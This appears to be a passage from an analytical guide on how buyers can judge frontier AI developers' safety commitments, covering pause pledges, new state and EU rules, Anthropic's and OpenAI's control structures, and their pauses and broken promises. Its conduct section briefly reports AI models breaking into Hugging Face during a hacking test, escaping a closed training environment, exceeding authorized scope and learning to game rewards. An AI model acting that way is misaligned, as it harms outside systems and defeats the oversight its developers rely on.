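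| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" | Leadership, which can override the Safety Advisory Group | At Google DeepMind, "unclear which internal body can halt deployment" without the executives |
| Who checks? | Outside reviewers, compulsory only in some cases | Outside testers, when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Google DeepMind needs an "independent audit" and Meta "auditing mechanisms" |
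| How changed? | Board approves, after consulting the Trust | Leadership approves, under board oversight | Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened earlier pledges to pause |

A numerical limit isn't necessarily strict. One limit in xAI's framework of August 2025 allowed a release if the model lied in fewer than half the cases on a benchmark of honesty under pressure. Anthropic's thresholds are stricter, though they rely more on words than numbers. None of the five companies does well on the fourth question, because in each one the final say belongs to executives or to nobody in particular.

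### The pledge to pause, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording was less direct. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's plans to go public, quotes the policy as stating that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. The commentary also points out that Anthropic reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers would not match them.

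Anthropic kept the pledge in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in October 2024. The company could deploy or store a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were already in place. If Anthropic needed those safeguards and didn't have them, it had to reduce the risk promptly by other means and pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was ready. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so endangered the world, but it would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

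Version 2.0 also made it harder for outsiders to see when a pause was due. Anthropic replaced tests named in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from danger, and SaferAI lowered Anthropic's rating within a week for that reason. Full assessments became due every six months instead of every three. Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page the ways it broke the first version. One set of tests was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities, and tests in one area weren't designed to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal each time. In several cases it responded by relaxing the rule, which may have been sensible but meant that the same lapse would no longer count as a breach.

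The obligation ended on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic replaced it with published safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and with a risk report every three to six months. What remains of the pledge is in an appendix on competitors. There Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

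- It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has such a model, and there is strong evidence that every competitor with one, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its own risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions.

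Neither promise applies if a single competitor is close behind and careless, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in the race that people who worry about AI most often describe. The appendix also doesn't require a pause over a model that could help make weapons but can't automate research. For such a model, the company promises to maintain its protections but doesn't say what it would do if they proved inadequate. A later revision made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, and it has since chosen to move the start of a training run from November to January, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports.

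Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, it argues, the least careful would set the pace and the careful would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI largely accepted the argument, saying that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing protection and that an honest limit was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. GovAI also warned that other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken theirs too.

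Critics object mainly to what Anthropic had led people to believe, and most don't dispute that competition is a problem. One participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic could have said directly if its policy depended on what rivals did, and that the old policy was plainly presented as unconditional. Anthropic employees had reportedly told one long-standing critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as the mast bound Ulysses when he sailed past the sirens. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also objects to the new condition, arguing that a pledge to slow down only if every rival does the same never has to be kept, since one of them will always refuse.

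The critics are right about how the pledge was presented, even though a close reader could have found the exceptions. Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to make an unconditional pledge, but it applied equally in 2023, when competitors already existed. Customers who chose Anthropic because of the pledge saw it end after 29 months.

The pledge was also a weaker signal than it looked. Let *C* be what a pause would cost a careless developer, *b* the value of a reputation for safety, and *p* the chance that the developer would really have to pause instead of rewriting the policy. The pledge puts off a careless developer only if

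*pC* > *b*.

If a pause would cost $2 billion and the reputation is worth $100 million (both figures are invented), *p* has to be above 5%. A company whose board can amend the pledge may reasonably expect *p* to be lower. Traders on a prediction market once put the chance that Anthropic would ever pause under its policy at about 33%, and by mid-2026 they put it at about 2%. Some may have thought that no model would make a pause necessary, but the price fell each time Anthropic revised the policy.

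### What the others do if a rival is careless

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. The clauses work differently, and outsiders would notice the use of some more easily than others.

OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). To do so, it must confirm that the rival has done this, conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition sets a low floor. If the rival's safeguards stop 20% of attacks, OpenAI could let its own fall from 90% to 25% and still meet that condition. Only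 its own judgement about overall risk would prevent that. The public announcement is more useful to a buyer because it would show that OpenAI had used the clause.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework have the broadest wording. In them, the company recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, arguing that they achieve little unless everyone adopts them, and warns that its own adoption may depend on what others do. A buyer can't tell from this which safeguards Google DeepMind would keep if no other company had them.

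Meta's framework of February 2025 included the comparison with rivals in its risk threshold rather than in a separate clause. A model counted as dangerous if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out an attack. Once a competitor had released a model with the same ability, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable the attack, so it could fall below the threshold without a policy change or an announcement. On paper, Meta was also the strictest of the three, since it promised to stop developing a model at its highest risk level. The reviewers' finding suggests that this promise has since weakened.

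Taken together, these clauses have the same defect. If every developer's restraint depends on the others, each can cite the others as a reason not to go first. A company that sincerely wants to stop but can't do so alone should welcome a law that also binds its rivals. Anthropic has now asked for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation on risk assessments, audits, resident outside evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the overall pace of development. The institute's reviewers told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments. Supporting a law is easier than obeying it, but a developer that cites its rivals as the reason it can't pause undermines that excuse if it then opposes rules for them.

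### What the law requires, and what a framework still reveals

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place. Governments have begun to replace it, but so far their rules mostly require developers to publish and report. GovAI traces the Californian, New York and European rules partly to industry frameworks like Anthropic's.

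California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law forbids materially false statements about whether the developer is following its framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

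New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It similarly requires developers to publish a framework, gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by adding independent audits. These could help buyers more than another published policy, because an auditor can compare a company's policy with what the company did.

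The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which includes writing a safety framework and giving it to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of the code.

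Publishing a framework was already weak evidence that a developer takes safety seriously, because it requires little effort. Now that the law obliges large developers to publish one, it is hardly evidence at all. The Future of Life Institute saw the law's effect as the deadlines approached, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published new or fuller frameworks. Buyers should therefore give a company no credit for having a framework that the law requires.

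The same laws may make the frameworks' contents more informative. If a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, precise promises are legally riskier than vague ones, but less so for a developer that intends to keep them. The effect is probably small so far, because California's maximum penalty equals about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it earned in the first half of 2026. Securities law is a stronger deterrent for a listed company, which may be one reason Anthropic's prospectus disclosed more about the automated-research threshold than its policy page did.

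Some developers now describe their legal compliance and their voluntary safety practices in separate documents. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European requirements, while keeping its Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. Promises that appear only in the voluntary document may show effort beyond what the law requires, but they are also the easiest for a company to drop.

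The best check on a framework is whether the company has done what it promised by the date it gave. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) offers an example. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its filters on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined, by 1 January 2027. On 19 October it reported that it had met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of its bug bounties on biological weapons between April and September. Anthropic assessed the result itself, so it deserves less weight than an outside test would. But Anthropic had published the goal, the deadline and the method of comparison in February, so it could not quietly switch to an easier target later.

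## Checking who can stop a release

Safety frameworks mostly leave the final decision on a release to executives, so a buyer needs to know who could overrule them. The frameworks contain little about this, but company charters and stock market filings contain a good deal.

Tracing control means finding out who approves a release, and who can reverse that decision or dismiss the person who made it. The next step is to find out who appoints and removes the people with that power, and to repeat this until reaching someone nobody can remove. It also matters what each person gains if the model ships. An executive with billions of dollars in shares may read a worrying test result differently from a trustee who owns none.

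A legal power to intervene also has to be usable before a model is released. A body that can only replace directors, and that learns about a model after its launch, is poorly placed to stop a release that is days away.

### What Anthropic's directors owe the public

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out the duties of its board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its directors must by law balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

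This duty allows directors to be careful but does little to make them so. Directors who hold back a profitable model can cite the public purpose if stockholders complain, but they can also cite the stockholders' interests to justify releasing it. Under Delaware law, directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that nobody of sound judgement would approve.

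Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, which excludes people harmed by a model who own no shares. In a listed company, the stockholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so a modest group of investors could bring a case, though they would struggle to win it.

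Anthropic acknowledges much of this in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company explains that its legal form lets directors consider the public when they decide whether to deploy a system, but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. Anthropic created the Trust to fill that gap.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how Anthropic divided its stock before listing. Classes F and T have one share each.

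| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
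| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders control the Class F share, because each founder has one vote on how to use it. If every Class A share were voted for a proposal and four founders opposed it, the proposal would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. Issuing more stock doesn't change those percentages.

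The founders need to own very little of Anthropic to keep this power. Together they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Lichtenberg equates 846.8 million shares with about 5% of the company, which puts the founders' combined stake at roughly 10%. Any four of them can decide a general vote while owning about 6%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share.

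Public shareholders get the deciding vote only if the founders can't agree. If three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so the side with more of those Class A votes wins.

The founders' control ends only after most of them have left. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. The Class F share would therefore disappear about 18 months after the fifth founder left. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover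 slower.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It gained more seats as time passed and the company raised money, and can now elect a majority. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the board had seven seats in September, one of them vacant. On a board of seven, the Trust would choose at least four directors, and the founders would normally have enough votes to choose the rest.

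Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that they can't dismiss the chief executive either. To stop a release against his wishes, the trustees would first have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected. Those directors could then use their majority to order a delay or appoint a new chief executive.

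The directors already in office could stop a release much faster than the trustees could, so they matter more in the week before a launch. Two of them, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trustees' right to advance notice of certain important board decisions. Anthropic's safety framework also entitles them to its risk reports, and lets them veto a release only if Anthropic justifies it mainly by pointing to the risk from other companies' models. However, the board can rewrite the framework after consulting the trustees.

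The trustees' strongest qualification is having no financial interest in Anthropic. Under the original rules they also elect their own successors, so they don't depend on the founders for their seats. The four trustees in office in October were the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah (the Trust's chair), the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the economist and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty.

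None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research, unlike Paul Christiano, an original trustee who left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Safety expertise may matter less for choosing directors than for judging a model, but trustees who can't tell a thorough risk report from a superficial one will have trouble knowing when to replace the directors who accepted it.

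### Who can overrule the Trust

Under the 2023 design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Another post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the company's charter and criticized the Trust for leaving a departed director's seat unfilled.

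The second post also discussed a clause that lets Anthropic and some groups of long-standing stockholders enforce the terms of the Trust. Someone outside the Trust needs this power because the Trust exists for a purpose and has no individual beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, though the clause could look like a way for investors to control it. The post's author had heard that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break their own rules, but had not verified this.

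The employees' votes became important after the listing. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. A majority of the seven founders must also agree. Anthropic refers readers to the "Description of Capital Stock" section of its prospectus for the employees' rights. Anyone relying on the Trust should check there how large a majority of Class E is needed, and for which decisions.

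The employees are a check on the founders because many of them joined Anthropic for its mission. But they aren't neutral about a release. The Class E shares have no financial value, but staff at AI companies usually also own ordinary stock or options, which could lose value in a long delay. They also work for the executives whose decision the Trust would be challenging.

The Trust is some evidence that the company takes safety seriously, because the founders can't remove it whenever they like. It would be stronger evidence if the people who could overrule the Trust did not work for or run the company it oversees. The Trust's position should improve once the founders leave, because the Class E shares disappear along with the Class F share, but that does little to address concerns about the next few years.

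The founders stand to gain a lot from successful releases. Each had about $20 billion in shares at the offering price, so a launch that raises the share price by 1% makes a founder about $200 million richer on paper, or $40 million after the 80% pledge. Anthropic's voting structure protects it from impatient shareholders, but it still has to pay its suppliers. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. With $131 billion on hand, Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for some months.

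Only Anthropic's management, its board or a government can directly stop an ordinary release. The European Commission, for example, can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the EU and can fine it for refusing. Outside reviewers such as METR can publish what they find, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for their approval.

### When OpenAI's board used its power

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had more direct power than Anthropic's Trust has now. A non-profit controlled the company, and investors had no vote on who sat on its six-person board. On 17 November, four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had a clear legal right to dismiss him.

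Within five days, by the night of 21 November, the board had agreed to take Altman back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to him and any staff who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Many of them had money at stake, because they would soon be able to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors had explained so little that potential supporters had almost no grounds for defending the decision. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, changed sides and signed the employees' letter. Only one of the four kept a seat on the board.

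The board could remove a chief executive, but it could not stop the staff from resigning or Microsoft from hiring them. If the directors had held out, they might have been left with an almost empty company while its former staff built similar models at Microsoft, outside the non-profit's control.

OpenAI's dismissal of Altman was an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because accounts differ on whether safety was a reason for it and the directors were not trying to block a particular release. According to Fortune, safety was reportedly one reason. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. A board would have a better chance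 of enforcing a one-month delay to a single model, because that would threaten the staff's jobs and savings much less than dismissing a popular chief executive.

The OpenAI crisis still gives reason to doubt that Anthropic's employees would defend the Trust. OpenAI's staff overturned their board's decision by threatening to leave. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic staff who side with the founders could do something similar with a vote. If they were as united as OpenAI's employees, even an 80% threshold would not protect the trustees.

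### Who can stop a release at OpenAI now

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation also received about 26% of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at around $130 billion.

At OpenAI, staff on the Safety Advisory Group review the test results before a release and make a recommendation. The company's leadership can reject that recommendation or decide without waiting for it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then overrule the leadership by requiring more safeguards or halting the release. OpenAI therefore has a body outside management with an explicit power to stop any model, which Anthropic lacks.

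That committee's independence depends on the foundation's board, which supplies the committee's members and chooses its own successors. When the new structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee.

The exception was Zico Kolter, the committee's chair at the time, who attended the company's board meetings only as an observer. (Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan, which launched a safety ranking in December. Readers of its scores for OpenAI should know about this connection.) Delaware's attorney general also obtained a condition that the company's directors consider only its mission, not returns to stockholders, on questions of safety and security.

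The foundation also has a financial stake in OpenAI, whereas Anthropic's Trust has none in Anthropic. The foundation's money is for charity, but a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would have cost the foundation about $13 billion at the 2025 valuation.

### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' power comes from shares with ten votes each. Let *b* be the fraction of a company's voting shares that carry ten votes, and suppose the rest carry one. The owners of the ten-vote shares have a majority if

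10*b* > 1 − *b*,

which is true whenever *b* is more than 1/11, or about 9%.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet. Someone who wanted to stop a Gemini release could appeal to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, then to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and then to the board, which Page and Brin can replace. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the talks reportedly failed in 2021.

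Control is much easier to trace at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive and holds about 60% of the shareholder votes, so the directors who could overrule him need his support to keep their seats.

Elon Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which owns xAI. He is chief executive, and the company's listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but had given up that status by May 2024.

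None of these three companies has a body like Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's foundation. A customer who buys from them relies on the judgement of one or two founders and the managers they keep. Mistral and DeepSeek are private and disclose less about who controls them, so outsiders can't fully trace who could stop a release there.

### Protection from shareholders, or from everyone

Anthropic argues that founder control protects its mission. It told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of that mission, and warned that its structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares. The argument is reasonable, because shareholders can have a motive to punish caution. If delaying a release would cost a listed company a tenth of its annual revenue, shareholders who plan to sell within the year would have a strong reason to vote out the directors who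 ordered the delay. At Anthropic, those shareholders don't have enough votes to do so.

Investors often accept this kind of arrangement. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those figures may reassure someone worried about returns, but they are not evidence that founders take better care of the public.

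The opposite reading is that founders have freed themselves from the people who might have corrected them. Shareholders sometimes press for safety rather than quick profits. At Meta, activist investors spent years raising concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, but Zuckerberg's control allowed the company to resist them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, The Straits Times reports.

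Independent guardians can also be unaccountable. Fortune compares OpenAI's old board to the board Ben & Jerry's kept after Unilever bought the company. That board had authority over the brand's social mission, and Unilever couldn't easily remove its members. Several US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever in a dispute over the brand's decisions. A critic quoted in the article called the arrangement ill-considered because the board could do what it wanted, whatever the cost to its owner. Guardians whom nobody can remove may also be careless or wrong, which matters even to someone who mainly wants AI companies to be careful and is happy for guardians to impose such costs.

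Founder control makes a company follow its founders' wishes more closely, whether those wishes are careful or reckless. It is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone else can refuse a founder. Anthropic and OpenAI are both better in this respect than Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, but it's harder to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's committee has more direct power, while Anthropic's trustees have less to gain from a release and are more separate from the board they oversee. These structures alone don't give a buyer enough reason to switch from one to the other.

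### Whether employees can speak

Employees often learn about a risky release before any trustee or regulator does, so it matters whether they can warn people outside the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists exposed the agreement, OpenAI dropped these terms and released most former employees from them.

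*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of having used concealed clauses of the same kind in severance agreements, and of backing down only after the criticism of OpenAI. A co-founder later described the clauses as ambiguous, which former employees dispute, according to the post. This is a critic's account, not a court's finding, but it is a reason to ask Anthropic the same questions as its rivals. The AI Safety Index noted that Meta has gone further and enforced such an agreement.

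California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. But the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team, or a contractor who runs tests, may not qualify. Federal rules also forbid companies from stopping anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation, such as misleading investors about safety.

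Outsiders can check whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, whether the policy covers contractors and former staff, and whether it lets people go straight to a regulator. They can also look for a public statement releasing former employees from promises not to criticize the company and from any promise to keep those agreements secret. Lawsuits and arbitration cases sometimes show whether the company has enforced such promises.

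Individual severance agreements are usually private, and so are the number of internal warnings and how managers responded to them. An absence of complaints is therefore hard to interpret, because a former employee who stays quiet may have been happy with the company's safety work or may have signed a promise not to discuss it. Former staff who criticize a developer under their own names and keep their shares are better evidence that people there are free to speak.

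## Checking conduct when safety is expensive

A buyer can learn more from a developer's past decisions than from its policies or charter, as long as a careless company would have decided differently. Simple probability helps the buyer work out how much weight a decision deserves.

### How much one observation should count

Suppose a buyer thinks a developer is equally likely to be serious about safety or careless, and then learns that it has done something encouraging. The buyer should ask what share of serious companies would have done the same, and what share of careless ones. The first share divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which updates the odds that the company is serious:

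odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose 95% of companies that are serious about safety publish a safety framework, and so do 90% of careless ones. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so a buyer who thought a company was 50% likely to be serious should move to 95 / (95 + 90), or 51%, after seeing its framework. Suppose also that 40% of serious companies would make some expensive sacrifice for safety, but only 10% of careless ones would. The ratio is 4, so seeing a company make that sacrifice should move the buyer from 50% to 80%.

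A buyer can also learn from what a company hasn't done. On the same figures, 5% of serious companies and 10% of careless ones have no framework, so a buyer should put the chance that a company without one is serious at 33%. For a company that hasn't made the sacrifice, the chance drops only to 40%, because 60% of serious companies haven't made it either.

The ratio also depends on the circumstances of the pause. After a model has broken into another company's computers, even a careless developer may pause work, if only to avoid a lawsuit. If 90% of serious companies and 60% of careless ones would pause at that point, the ratio is 1.5, and a pause raises a buyer's estimate that the developer is serious from 50% to only 60%. A buyer should therefore ask what the developer gave up for each delay and whether an incident, a law or a commercial reason would have forced it anyway.

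A buyer can combine separate observations by multiplying their ratios. If a careful company is 4 times as likely as a careless one to make each of two unrelated sacrifices, seeing both would raise even odds that a company is careful to 16 to 1, or 94%. Two pauses that followed the same accident are closer to one observation. Nobody knows the true percentages, but guessing them makes a buyer think about what a careless company would have done, which is easy to forget when reading a company's announcement.

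### Delays, pauses and shelved releases

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in the second half of 2026. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then gradually resumed the work. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed one large training run until 28 August.

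On 18 August, OpenAI cited the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity as its reasons. It wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that its expanded monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The monitoring is better evidence than the two-week pause because OpenAI has to keep paying for it after press coverage ends.

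But the break-in would have pushed most companies to stop. OpenAI's framework also required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and California penalizes false statements about following a framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, so the delay lasted weeks.

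OpenAI paused again that month, after a model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be closed. cash.ch's *Nach Hacks* reports that training resumed on 1 October after eleven days. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of web content instead of the live internet. This probably makes it harder to teach the models to use the web, but an accident had again forced the company to act.

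OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. The company had planned an October release, but the model reportedly didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI acted on its own tests, although it also had a commercial reason to wait, since business customers dislike software that exceeds its instructions. It may have lost little by waiting, because Gray Swan was already publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December.

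Anthropic's pauses after its own incidents in July were smaller. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Stopping a safety evaluation is a sacrifice only if a release has to wait for the evaluation. Suspending training environments is a bigger sacrifice, but most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

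The same post describes earlier steps that Anthropic took without a public accident forcing it to. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

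These are real sacrifices, and their timing makes them more informative than the pauses in July and August. But Anthropic published this account only after the incidents, when it had reason to show it had been careful. Some of the work also had commercial value, because faulty training environments lead to worse products and better security protects trade secrets. Its later decision to postpone a training run from November to January is harder to explain as an attempt to protect its reputation.

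A developer can make pauses like these and still speed up overall. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down while METR was doing that assessment. He was asking for a slowdown that would bind everyone, so he wasn't breaking a promise, but a buyer shouldn't assume that Anthropic has slowed down on its own.

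Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down. Before giving Meta much credit, a buyer would need to know how long the delay lasted and what the company changed. Many software releases are late, and citing safety makes a delay look better.

### Promises kept and broken

Promises with a number or a date are the easiest to check. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests and never came close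 to providing the promised share.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, it might have 1, 2, 4 and 8 units over four years, or 15 in total. A fifth of the original unit in each of those years comes to 0.8 units, about 5% of the total. A buyer who hears a promise like this should ask what total the percentage refers to, and whether the company will publish figures showing that it delivered the computing power it promised.

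Companies have also released models without system cards, the reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published a model card about six weeks later. xAI also missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework by more than three months.

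A report costs very little compared with a training run, so a company earns almost no credit for publishing one on time, but failing to publish one is informative. If 10% of serious companies and 40% of careless ones would be late (these figures are also invented), a late report should lower a buyer's estimate of the chance that a company is serious from 50% to 20%. Lateness is weaker evidence when the company can reasonably argue that a model is too minor to need a report. California law now requires these reports for frontier models, so a company that misses one may also be breaking the law.

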